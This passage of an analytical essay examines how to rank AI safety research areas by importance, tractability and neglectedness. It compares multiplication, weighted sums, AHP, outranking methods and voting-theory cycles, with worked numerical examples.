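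Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Alignment research may fail both conditions, because many of its areas are young and one method could matter more than all the others. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern, but says returns might increase at very small scales.

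### Averages of uncertain factors

If the factors are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong average product even when every average is correct. Suppose importance and tractability depend on which of two equally likely states of the world is real, and each averages 5.5. Multiplying the averages gives 30.25. If the pairs of values are (10, 1) and (1, 10), the product is 10 in both states, so its mean is 10. If the pairs are (10, 10) and (1, 1), the products are 100 and 1, so the mean is 50.5.

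As with the survey's averaged ratings, the difference is the covariance of importance and tractability, which is −20.25 in the first case and +20.25 in the second. Separate estimates of the two factors contain no information about their covariance.

Negative covariance is plausible for alignment because the harder it is to align AI, the larger the risk and the slower the research progress. Suppose a hard world and an easy world are equally likely. In the hard world, solving an area's problem would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points, and doubling the area's resources would solve 1 per cent of the problem. In the easy world, the figures are 1 point and 10 per cent. Doubling the resources then cuts the risk by 0.1 points in either world, but multiplying the averages gives about 0.3 points, which is three times too high.

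Averaging logarithmic scores doesn't remove the problem. It gives the right answer in this example only because the product is the same in both worlds. If the high values occur together in one world and the low values in the other, doubling the resources cuts the risk by 1 point in the first and 0.01 points in the second. The mean reduction is 0.505 points, but the average scores still correspond to 0.1, about a fifth of that. Averaging therefore makes an area look mediocre when it would be excellent in one world and nearly useless in the other.

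Uncertainty about spending also matters because the formula divides by spending. If an area's annual spending, R, is equally likely to be $1 million or $100 million, dividing by the average of $50.5 million gives a neglectedness about 25 times lower than averaging the two possible values of 1/R. The average of 1/R is correct for a funder adding one dollar.

However, a funder who pays the full, uncertain cost of many similar projects should divide total good by total cost instead of averaging the ratios. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* lists published estimates that change with this choice. One is 54 or 31 depending on the order of averaging and dividing, and another, for scientific research, is 19 or 12. The safest method is to estimate the whole product in each possible state, then average over the states.

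### Two tables that nobody multiplied

Two well-known tables rate AI safety research on criteria that resemble the framework's, but their numbers have no units to cancel. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, gave each of 12 areas one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, with a short reason for each rating:

| Areas | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
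|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness; honest AI; moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy; cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection; Trojans (hidden harmful behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI for better forecasts and political decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |

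They did not multiply the dots, and they declined to name a single most important area because they wanted a diversified portfolio. A funder would have learned little about importance from the products, since nine of the twelve areas have the maximum importance rating. Transparency, which includes interpretability, would come last with a product of 3, behind interpretable uncertainty with 4. If each extra dot meant a tenfold increase, the two would tie.

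A dot does not seem to stand for a fixed amount. Woodside and Hendrycks estimated that interpretable uncertainty had about half an order of magnitude more researchers than anomaly detection (roughly three times as many), and gave it one dot fewer for neglectedness. But they gave three dots each to power-averseness, which had a handful of researchers, and automated moral philosophy, which had none.

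The other table is by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas out of 10 for how much contributions to them would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He also scored their educational value and their neglect in 2015 and 2020, with a forecast for 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and did not multiply them. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect, as a test, gives these rankings:

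| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 (1st) | 40 (1st) |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 (2nd) | 16 (joint 5th) |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 (3rd) | 28 (2nd) |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 (joint 4th) | 21 (3rd) |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 (joint 4th) | 18 (4th) |
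| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 (6th) | 16 (joint 5th) |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 (7th) | 12 (7th) |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 (8th) | 0 (joint 9th) |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 (9th) | 1 (8th) |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (10th) | 0 (joint 9th) |

Computational social choice studies algorithms for group decisions, and agent foundations is the theory of agents and how they make decisions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems together by trial and error, and preference learning teaches a system what people want.

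Interpretability falls from second to joint fifth entirely because of the forecast that its neglect score would drop from 6 to 2. Someone planning a ten-year career in 2020 might reasonably have used the average of the two, 4. Interpretability would then have scored 32, just ahead of computational social choice with 31.5.

Critch expected interpretability to become less neglected because companies would need it to develop their products. By 2022, according to Woodside and Hendrycks, it had a large community and plenty of funding. AI companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since run interpretability teams. This growth doesn't show that the forecast was right, because Critch defined neglect as a lack of technical progress relative to what is needed, and Woodside and Hendrycks thought the area had repeatedly missed its goals. An area with many researchers and few results is still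 neglected by Critch's definition, though not by theirs.

The definition also makes the test product hard to interpret. Critch's helpfulness scores already describe what further contributions would do, so multiplying them by the remaining need may count the same thing twice. For human–robot interaction, he offered a second set of neglect scores, each a point lower, for readers who wanted to influence a small field early. Using that set would move the area from joint fourth to joint sixth in 2020.

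Educational value doesn't belong in the product either, because an area with two separate benefits is worth their sum, even if one is small. Agent foundations, for example, gets only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for what a researcher can learn from it, the highest score in that column.

Preference learning has since become central to the AI industry, as Critch feared. OpenAI used a form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT, which came out in 2022.

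Multi-agent reinforcement learning also grew quickly. A commenter on Woodside and Hendrycks's post cited a count of nearly 10,000 papers on it from 2020 alone, and asked how this fitted with their three dots for the neglectedness of cooperative AI. Cooperative AI is a different problem. Many people train groups of AI agents, but in 2022 few worked on making them cooperate safely. By 2025, safety in multi-agent systems scored well in the expert survey.

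### Zeros

Critch's forecast of 0 for neglect gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a product of 0. The product would still be 0 if the area's helpfulness were 10, so a funder who relied on it would have no reason to look at helpfulness. Preference learning also has a product of 0, though Critch considered it half as helpful.

A zero should have this effect only if further work would add nothing. Critch's remarks suggest that some work in the area would add something. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, and a forecast that the whole field will make enough progress doesn't imply that this part will.

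The 80,000 Hours formula avoids the problem because it defines neglectedness as 1/R, which never reaches zero however large an area's resources R are. On the guide's logarithmic scale, a neglectedness score of 0 means that an area receives about $100 billion a year, and because the scores are added, a 0 leaves the others unchanged. But the guide has no score for zero solvability. Its lowest solvability score means that doubling the resources would solve 0.01 per cent of the problem, so even an impossible research programme is rated as slightly solvable.

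### Research that does harm

Logarithmic scores can't represent harm either, because negative numbers have no logarithm. The lowest score for scale, 0, is equivalent to saving about three lives, so anyone who thinks a research area would make things worse can't express that with any available score.

Critch's scores also can't go below 0, though he took harmful uses into account when he set them. He gave robustness research a 1 for helpfulness partly because he expected it mostly to speed up the release of AI products. He made the same complaint about preference learning, and argued that alignment research in general gives society less time to agree on rules for powerful AI. He thought multi-agent research would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. A score of 1 could therefore mean a small benefit with little risk, or a large benefit almost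 entirely offset by harm.

One can disagree with Critch about the sign. If companies weigh reliability against other qualities when they decide to release a system, better robustness will lead them to release safer systems as well as release them earlier. Someone who believes this might give robustness a high score, while Critch's account might lead others to want a negative one.

In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks discussed whether progress in each area would also make AI systems more capable in general, which they wanted safety research to avoid. They kept this question separate from their dot ratings.

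Leventov's *Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes downside risk as another factor alongside scale, solvability and neglectedness. It responds to an agenda from the software company AE Studio that listed ten neglected approaches to alignment, including several that use brain–computer interfaces. Leventov singled out a plan to train AI on signals from people's brains, which might lead a system to manipulate the signal instead of helping the person. AE Studio had already acknowledged that many of its ideas have a "double-edged sword quality". For example, an interface that makes people more capable could also help people with bad intentions.

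Leventov is right that an assessment should include harm, but multiplying by a rating for it would not work. Suppose the rating runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for the safest research. A dangerous area with a rating of 0.2 keeps a fifth of its score, so if its scale is large enough it can still outrank a safe one. No positive rating can turn a positive score negative. Harm has to enter as a subtraction within scale:

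expected good = (chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm).

A comment on Leventov's post gives figures for this from the default settings of a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In the model, a large project to reduce AI risk has a 97.3 per cent chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, it has a 70 per cent chance of helping and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm, and the harm is 30 per cent as large as the benefit would have been. The expected effect is 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.61 of the full benefit, multiplied by the 2.7 per cent chance of having any effect. The possibility of harm therefore lowers the project's expected value by only about 13 per cent. The harm would have to be more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit to make the expected value negative. The commenter notes, however, that almost all of the model's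 estimates become negative under settings that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

Others think the odds are closer to even. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who tends to put the odds that his work does more good than harm at slightly worse than 51 to 49. Its author thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but isn't very confident in that figure.

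If the possible benefit and harm are the same size, a 51 per cent chance of benefit and a 49 per cent chance of harm leave 2 per cent of the scale that an optimist would enter. Chances of 60 and 40 per cent leave 20 per cent. This tenfold difference equals two points in 80,000 Hours' scoring system, the same as the gap between evaluation methods and interpretability in the worked example.

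## Weighted sums and what the weights mean

A sum handles harm more easily than a product, because a negative score lowers the total. Sums are also the main tool of multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing between options that differ on several criteria. A 2009 British government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, recommends a weighted sum for most public decisions that need a numerical model. Gan, Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *When to use what*, found that about 86 per cent of 96 sustainability indices add their components, and that nearly half weight them equally.

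The additive model has two steps. A value function v turns an area's performance on each criterion into a score, and a weighted sum combines the scores:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a).

Value functions can be curved. A funder can score the worst level on a criterion 0 and the best 100, then look for the level worth 50, where moving up from the worst level to this one is worth as much as moving from this one to the best. The 2026 security agenda's recoding of its importance ratings was a very steep value function.

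As with unweighted sums, moving a scale's zero point never changes the order, but changing its unit can. Multiplying the first criterion's scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying w₁ by 10, so the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the funder also divides w₁ by 10.

Munda and Nardo (2005) point out in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that a weight can't express importance alone. If an option loses one unit on criterion j, it must gain wⱼ/wᵣ units on criterion r to keep the same total, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. In their example, 100 million euros of GDP makes up for a fall of one percentage point in a country's share of protected species. The weight on species must then be 100 million times the weight on GDP if GDP is measured in euros, but 100 times if it is measured in millions of euros, even though the trade-off is the same.

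### Swing weights

The usual way to find such exchange rates is to compare swings. A swing is a move from the worst to the best level on a criterion, and the funder judges how much one criterion's swing is worth relative to another's. British government guidance from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, explains the idea with a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

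In the guidance, a group first picks the criterion with the most valuable swing and gives it a weight of 100. A criterion whose swing is worth half as much gets 50. The group then rescales the weights to add up to 100 per cent and tests whether plausible changes alter the order of the options. In the guidance's example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5.

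The 2025 survey shows how this works for research areas. Take four of its areas, with their mean ratings for importance and tractability: mechanisms of reasoning (5.00, 3.50), evaluation methodology (4.14, 4.20), access control (4.75, 2.75) and uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far to trust a model's answers (3.75, 3.75). If w is the weight on a point of importance and 1 − w the weight on a point of tractability, mechanisms of reasoning beats evaluation methodology when

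0.86w > 0.70(1 − w),

or when w is above about 45 per cent. Access control leads uncertainty quantification by one point on importance and trails it by one point on tractability, so it wins when w is above 50 per cent. The full order is as follows:

| Weight on importance | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 17% | Evaluation | Uncertainty | Reasoning | Access |
| 17–45% | Evaluation | Reasoning | Uncertainty | Access |
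| 45–50% | Reasoning | Evaluation | Uncertainty | Access |
| 50–70% | Reasoning | Evaluation | Access | Uncertainty |
| Over 70% | Reasoning | Access | Evaluation | Uncertainty |

These weights apply per rating point. Across all 76 areas, O'Brien and colleagues report mean importance from 2.00 to 5.00 and mean tractability from 2.33 to 4.33, so importance spans 3 points and tractability spans 2. A funder who considers a move across the full range equally valuable on both criteria is giving importance 40 per cent of the weight per point, which ranks evaluation methodology first and access control last.

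Suppose the funder cuts the list to these four areas and keeps the swing weights equal. The swings shrink to 1.25 points for importance and 1.45 for tractability, which raises importance's share of the weight per point to 54 per cent. Mechanisms of reasoning moves ahead of evaluation methodology, and access control moves ahead of uncertainty quantification. The funder should have judged the swings again when the list changed.

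All of this assumes the ratings are interval data, with equal steps between the answers. Access control's four importance ratings must have been three 5s and a 4. If the step from 4 to 5 on importance is worth half as much as the other steps, access control's lead over uncertainty quantification on that criterion falls from 1.00 to 0.875 or less, and access control scores lower overall at equal weights.

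### When one criterion is worthless without the other

The best argument against adding importance and tractability is that progress on a problem is worth nothing if solving the problem would do no good. In a weighted sum, an extra point of tractability adds the same amount to an area's total no matter how important the area is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, an area with no importance and perfect tractability scores 0.5 and ranks above an area that scores 0.45 on both.

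Under the 2024 guidance, criteria should be independent. If an expert asked to score an option on one criterion answers that "it depends on" another, the two may not be. A funder asked what extra tractability is worth should answer that it depends on importance. The security agenda's scores for importance and cost-effectiveness aren't independent either, because importance is part of cost-effectiveness. Adding the two scores would count importance twice.

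The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a more general model in 1976, with a term for the interaction between criteria. Let x be an area's score for importance and y its score for tractability, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The two-criterion version is

V = k₁x + k₂y + (1 − k₁ − k₂)xy.

An area with the worst level on both criteria has a value of 0, and one with the best level on both has a value of 1. Setting x = 1 and y = 0 shows that k₁ is the value of an area with the best importance and the worst tractability. Likewise, k₂ is the value of an area with the worst importance and the best tractability. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and the model is a weighted sum. If both are 0, only xy remains, so a pure product is the special case in which the worst level on either criterion gives an area a value of 0.

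The survey's published score lies between a sum and a pure product. A rating from 1 to 5 equals 1 + 4x, or 1 + 4y for tractability, so the product of the two ratings is

(1 + 4x)(1 + 4y) = 1 + 4x + 4y + 16xy.

Subtracting 1 from the product and dividing by 24 rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and gives x/6 + y/6 + 2xy/3. If the worst possible area counts as zero, the survey's method makes an area with the highest possible importance and the lowest possible tractability worth a sixth as much as one with the highest of both. Coding the answers from 0 to 4 makes it worth nothing. A funder can choose between the two codings by deciding how much a very important area is worth if $10 million would barely advance it.

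It is probably worth something, since a larger budget might work. But an easy area of no importance is worth nothing, so k₂ should be 0. The model then becomes

V = x[k₁ + (1 − k₁)y],

which is still a product, but one in which the lowest tractability rating counts as k₁ instead of 0. Access control beats uncertainty quantification in this version if k₁ is above 0.2. Mechanisms of reasoning beats evaluation methodology if k₁ is above about 0.02, so that comparison hardly depends on the answer.

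The extra term requires the funder to judge one more number, and models with more criteria can need many more. *Multi-criteria analysis* keeps to the weighted sum for ordinary decisions and suggests Keeney and Raiffa's models where risk is a major feature, as in some nuclear safety decisions. But the interaction between importance and tractability is too large to leave out.

### The analytic hierarchy process

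Another family of methods derives both the weights and the scores from pairwise comparisons. Bana e Costa and Vansnick write that Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in 1977 and that many applications and criticisms have followed. For each pair of criteria, the decision maker judges how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9, and then compares the options in the same way on each criterion.

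Suppose a funder says that importance matters twice as much as tractability, tractability three times as much as neglectedness, and importance four times as much as neglectedness. The first two answers imply that the last should have been six. AHP puts the answers in a table, or matrix:

| | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tractability | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
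| Neglectedness | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

It then looks for weights that keep their proportions when the matrix multiplies them. Mathematicians call such a set of weights an eigenvector. To find it, we can start with equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale them to add up to 1, and repeat until they stop changing. Here they settle at 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The factor by which the matrix multiplies them, λ, is 3.018. With n criteria and perfectly consistent answers, λ would equal n, so Saaty used

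(λ − n)/(n − 1)

as an index of inconsistency, and divided it by the average index for random answers. His usual limit for the result is 0.1. These answers give about 0.02. If the funder had instead said that neglectedness matters twice as much as importance, the result would have been above 0.6, and the funder should think again.

Judgments can pass this check and still give inaccurate weights. *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) gives an example with four options whose true priorities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. Ratios such as 1.4 and 2.33 are not on Saaty's scale, so a careful judge has to round them to 1 or 2. The rounded answers are perfectly consistent, but they tie the first three options at 0.286 each.

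Asking how many times as important one criterion is as another also invites people to ignore how much the options vary on each criterion, the mistake that swing weights are meant to prevent. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) insist that their weights represent importance and are not scaling constants. But AHP combines these weights in a weighted sum, where each one acts as an exchange rate whatever the person who chose it meant.

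### Rank reversal

AHP's best-known problem is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, started a long dispute about it. The original method divides each option's score on a criterion by the total for all the options. In the following invented example, the two criteria have equal weight:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Priority without C | Priority with C |
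|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.533 | 0.340 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.467 | 0.352 |
| C | 10 | 1 | – | 0.309 |

A beats B until C joins the list. C then comes last, but it puts B ahead of A.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) traces such reversals to a hidden change of unit. Adding C raises total importance from 9 to 19, so each point of importance contributes less than half as much as before. Total tractability rises only from 10 to 11. The weights, which were right for the old units, are now wrong. If the funder keeps dividing by the old totals, A and B keep their scores and C gets 0.606, which puts it first instead of last. Adjusting the weights to match the new totals gives the same order.

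Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of the total. Aires and Ferreira (2018) report in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that Saaty and Vargas answered in 1984 that this could cause reversals too, and that Belton and Gear replied that their method also required the weights to change. The example supports both points, since dividing by the highest score still puts B ahead of A once C arrives, unless the funder raises the weight on importance. Saaty and colleagues now recommend keeping the best of the original options as the standard and letting new options score above 1, which preserves the order of the existing options.

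They also argue that some reversals are reasonable. In a story they borrow, a woman in a small town slightly prefers one hat to another. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of her favourite, the woman buys the other hat to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. This is a good reason, but it concerns how rare the hat is, which she could treat as a separate criterion. Similarly, a research funder may find an area less attractive when other people start to fund it, but adding another area to a spreadsheet doesn't change how much work anyone is doing.

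Kazibudzki replies instead that estimated priorities contain errors, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. That is a fair warning about close results, but it doesn't explain the reversal above, where the ratings are exact and the arithmetic alone changes the order.

Some researchers have proposed using a weighted product instead of a weighted sum, because changing a criterion's unit doesn't change the resulting ranking. With equal weights, A beats B by 24 to 18 whether or not C is on the list. Saaty and colleagues object that, once each score is raised to the power of its weight, a small score on a minor criterion can become a larger factor than a big score on a major one. This objection is weak, because the size of a single factor depends on its unit and doesn't indicate an option's rank.

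Their better objection is that multiplying gives wrong answers when two criteria measure amounts of the same thing. If we ignore interest, an option that pays $9 now and $1 later is worth more than one that pays $4 both times, but its product is 9 and the other's is 16. Avoiding rank reversal is therefore not enough to justify a product.

### The case for equal weights

All this effort over weights may be unnecessary. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared expert judgment with simple sums that gave every variable the same weight. The sums predicted outcomes better than the experts did, and often better than regression, which fits the weights to past data. The table shows the correlation of each method's predictions with what happened:

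| Outcome | Judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing the relevant variables and bad at combining them. Regression weights are also unstable when data are scarce, and Dawes thought they might need 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. Moderate errors in the weights matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80. It is higher if X and Y are positively correlated, but falls to 0.50 if their correlation is −0.5.

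In one of Dawes's examples, experimenters showed people ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. They set each ellipse's value by multiplying these three quantities in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three quantities still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the people's estimates.

The top of the AI survey's list also changes little if we add the two mean ratings instead of multiplying them. The same eight areas stay in the first eight places, apart from two ties. The choice matters more for areas whose two ratings differ widely. Access control, for example, rises from 44th to tie with uncertainty quantification for 36th.

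Variables have to be comparable before they can be given equal weights. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add test scores in the hundreds to grades between 3 and 4 without standardising them, which means dividing each by its spread. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's later summary, which allows ranks as an alternative. In the AI survey, importance varies more than tractability, so standardising gives importance only about 43 per cent of the weight per point. This puts evaluation methodology back ahead of mechanisms of reasoning. But much of the variation in tractability is probably noise from small samples, and standardising gives that noise more influence.

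Dawes was willing to use equal weights even where nobody could measure the outcome. When policymakers in Denver could not agree on a new police bullet, researchers had ballistics experts rate the candidates for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and weighted the three equally. The city adopted a bullet that was better on all three than the one it had been using. But all but eight of the candidates were beaten by another on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

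The evidence that equal weights work comes from cases where predictions can be checked against outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses. The AI survey has no such outcomes yet, though it included a question about which indicators would best measure progress in each area. A funder who tracked those indicators for a few years could test whether high tractability ratings predicted progress. Testing the importance ratings would be much harder, because they concern harm that a solution would prevent.

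## Ranking by majority of criteria

A weighted sum needs equal steps between ratings and a fixed rate for trading one criterion against another. Outranking methods can work without either. For each pair of research areas, they check whether enough criteria favour the first and whether any criterion counts strongly against it. The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the best-known of these methods from the late 1960s. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* traces them to difficulties in applying value functions to practical problems.

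One attraction of ranking by majority of criteria is that a high score can't always make up for a low one. Munda (2008), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation for a Sustainable Economy*, gives the example of a student who gets 2 out of 10 in mathematics and passes because of a 10 in literature. A rule that allows this would also let a project's economic benefits make up for a very bad effect on the environment.

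### Votes and objections

Roy's first method, ELECTRE I, gives each criterion a number of votes. Area x outranks area y, meaning that it is at least as good overall, if it passes two tests. The first uses the concordance index:

c(x, y) = votes of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y ÷ all votes.

This index must reach a concordance threshold, such as 60 per cent. The second test, the veto, fails if y leads x by too much on any criterion.

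If area x outranks area y but y does not outrank x, x is preferred. If each outranks the other, the method treats them as equally good. If neither outranks the other, they are incomparable, meaning the ratings give no good reason to prefer either area or to call them equal.

Changing a criterion's unit doesn't affect the votes, because they are not exchange rates. As Bouyssou notes, only the combinations of criteria that reach the threshold count, so different votes can give the same results. With three criteria and a threshold of 51 per cent, votes of 49, 49 and 2 give all three criteria the same power, just as equal votes would, because any two criteria reach the threshold and no single one does.

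The concordance index uses only the order of the ratings. Bouyssou points out that a list of the gaps that count as large, such as "very high" against "low", is enough for the veto, so it doesn't need numerical differences between ratings.

Later versions of ELECTRE do use differences. In an example from Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *ELECTRE Methods*, two options have these scores on four equally weighted criteria:

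| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option has the higher mean, but raising the second's score on criterion 3 from 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse that. Suppose instead that the method ignores gaps of up to 1 point, counts gaps of more than 2 points as a full vote, and counts gaps in between as part of a vote. The second option then gets full votes from criteria 3 and 4 and 80 per cent of a vote from each of the others, so its concordance index is 0.9. (Figueira and colleagues print 0.8, but the four terms add up to 0.9.) The first option's index is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the second outranks the first, but the first does not outrank the second, whether the second's score on criterion 3 is 7.3 or 7.5. A veto for gaps above 3 points would also stop the first from outranking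 the second at any threshold, because the first trails by 3.1 on criterion 4.

Figueira and colleagues report that the method stays meaningful on ordinal scales if there is no zone of partial votes. If there is one, the coding affects the results only for gaps that fall in it.

Outranking adds little to the 2025 survey, which had only two criteria. If importance and tractability have equal votes and the threshold is above a half, the method prefers one area to another only when the first dominates, so roughly 800 pairs remain incomparable. If importance alone has enough votes to reach the threshold, the ranking follows importance. Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE better suited to problems with more than five criteria.

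### Three areas in a circle

With three criteria, majorities can contradict one another. Take three invented areas, graded from 1 to 3:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The products tie, but the tie depends on the codes. If we code the top level of importance as 4 instead of 3, A's product rises to 8 and A wins. The same change would make B win if applied to tractability, and C win if applied to neglectedness.

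None of these recodings affects a majority vote, because they don't change the order of the areas on any criterion. But the votes don't produce a ranking, because every area loses to another on two of the three criteria: B beats A on tractability and neglectedness, C beats B on importance and neglectedness, and A beats C on importance and tractability.

Each of these wins has two thirds of the votes, so a higher threshold would remove the cycle by making all three areas incomparable. In general, if there are no ties, a criterion can support at most k − 1 of the k steps in a cycle of k areas, because it can't rank each area above the next and also rank the last above the first. At least one step therefore has at most (k − 1)/k of the votes. A threshold above two thirds rules out cycles of three areas, but ruling out every cycle among 76 areas could require a nearly unanimous vote, with a threshold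 above 75/76.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in the eighteenth century. Munda credits a 1986 book by Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud with showing how closely voting theory and multi-criteria ranking are related. If we treat criteria as voters and research areas as candidates, Arrow's theorem of 1951 applies to priority lists. Suppose there are at least three areas, the criteria may order them in any way, and we want a rule that always turns those orders into a complete and consistent ranking. No rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

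- If every criterion puts one area above another, so does the ranking.
- The ranking of two areas depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always decides.

The order of the areas on each criterion therefore doesn't always determine an overall ranking. Majority voting meets all three conditions, but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Adding up each area's ranks always gives an order, but breaks the second condition. In the example, A and B have equal rank totals while C is on the list, but B ranks above A once C is removed. Multiplying the codes avoids the theorem only because it uses their sizes, which contain more information than their order.

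Cycles may be rare in short lists. If three criteria each put three areas in a random order, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. Cycles are more common in larger problems. Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that Condorcet's paradox has a 50 per cent chance of arising with 25 voters and 11 candidates. Agreement between criteria makes cycles less likely.

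Comparing areas by majority of criteria produces no cycle in the dot ratings that Woodside and Hendrycks gave to 12 areas in 2022. The areas have eight distinct profiles, which make 28 pairs. One profile dominates the other in 15 pairs, a majority of the criteria on which the profiles differ decides five more, and the remaining eight are tied. The profile of AI for cyberdefence and the one shared by power-averseness, honest AI and moral decision-making are never beaten, and they also have the highest products. Transparency has the lowest product but ties with interpretable uncertainty under majority comparison, because each is rated higher on one criterion.

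Such ties don't mean that two areas are equally good. Cyberdefence ties with automated moral philosophy, which ties with anomaly detection, but cyberdefence beats anomaly detection by two criteria to one.

### A veto for harm

A veto can break a cycle. Suppose B has a high risk of harm, A and C have a low risk, and the funder decides that a high-risk area can't outrank a low-risk one. A still outranks C, and C still outranks B, but B no longer outranks A. A doesn't outrank B either, because only importance favours A, so the two are incomparable.

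The veto prevents B from outranking safer areas, but it doesn't make them outrank B or remove B from consideration. ELECTRE I selects a shortlist in which no area outranks another and every excluded area is outranked by at least one on the list. Here the shortlist is A and B. A outranks C, so C is excluded, and nothing remaining outranks B.

The funder could also make low risk a fourth criterion with an equal vote. At a threshold of 50 per cent, A and C would outrank B and each other, and B would drop off the shortlist. At 60 per cent, B would return to it. A funder who wants to exclude dangerous research should do so directly. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the British civil service's Government Analysis Function notes that setting a minimum for each criterion can eliminate options before the analysis starts. Minimums can also be used when scores are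 added or multiplied.

Both kinds of rule are crude because they exclude an area just over the limit, however large its benefits. That may be right for research that could cause a catastrophe. But in the Rethink Priorities model, possible harm removed only a small part of a project's expected value, and excluding the project would lose the rest.

### PROMETHEE's net flows

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans presented in 1982, turns pairwise comparisons into a full ranking. For each criterion, a preference function P converts one area's lead over another into a number from 0 to 1. A weighted sum combines them:

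π(a, b) = w₁P₁(a, b) + … + wₙPₙ(a, b).

The positive flow φ⁺(a) is the average of π(a, x) over all other areas x and measures how strongly a beats them. The negative flow φ⁻(a) is the average of π(x, a) and measures how strongly they beat a. PROMETHEE I ranks one area above another only if the two flows don't conflict, and otherwise treats the pair as incomparable. PROMETHEE II ranks every area by its net flow, φ = φ⁺ − φ⁻.

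The simplest of the six standard preference functions gives any lead a 1, so it needs only the order. The other five depend on the size of the lead, so they need at least interval data and a decision about which leads are large. For example, one rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the lead grows to a chosen limit, and another ignores small leads.

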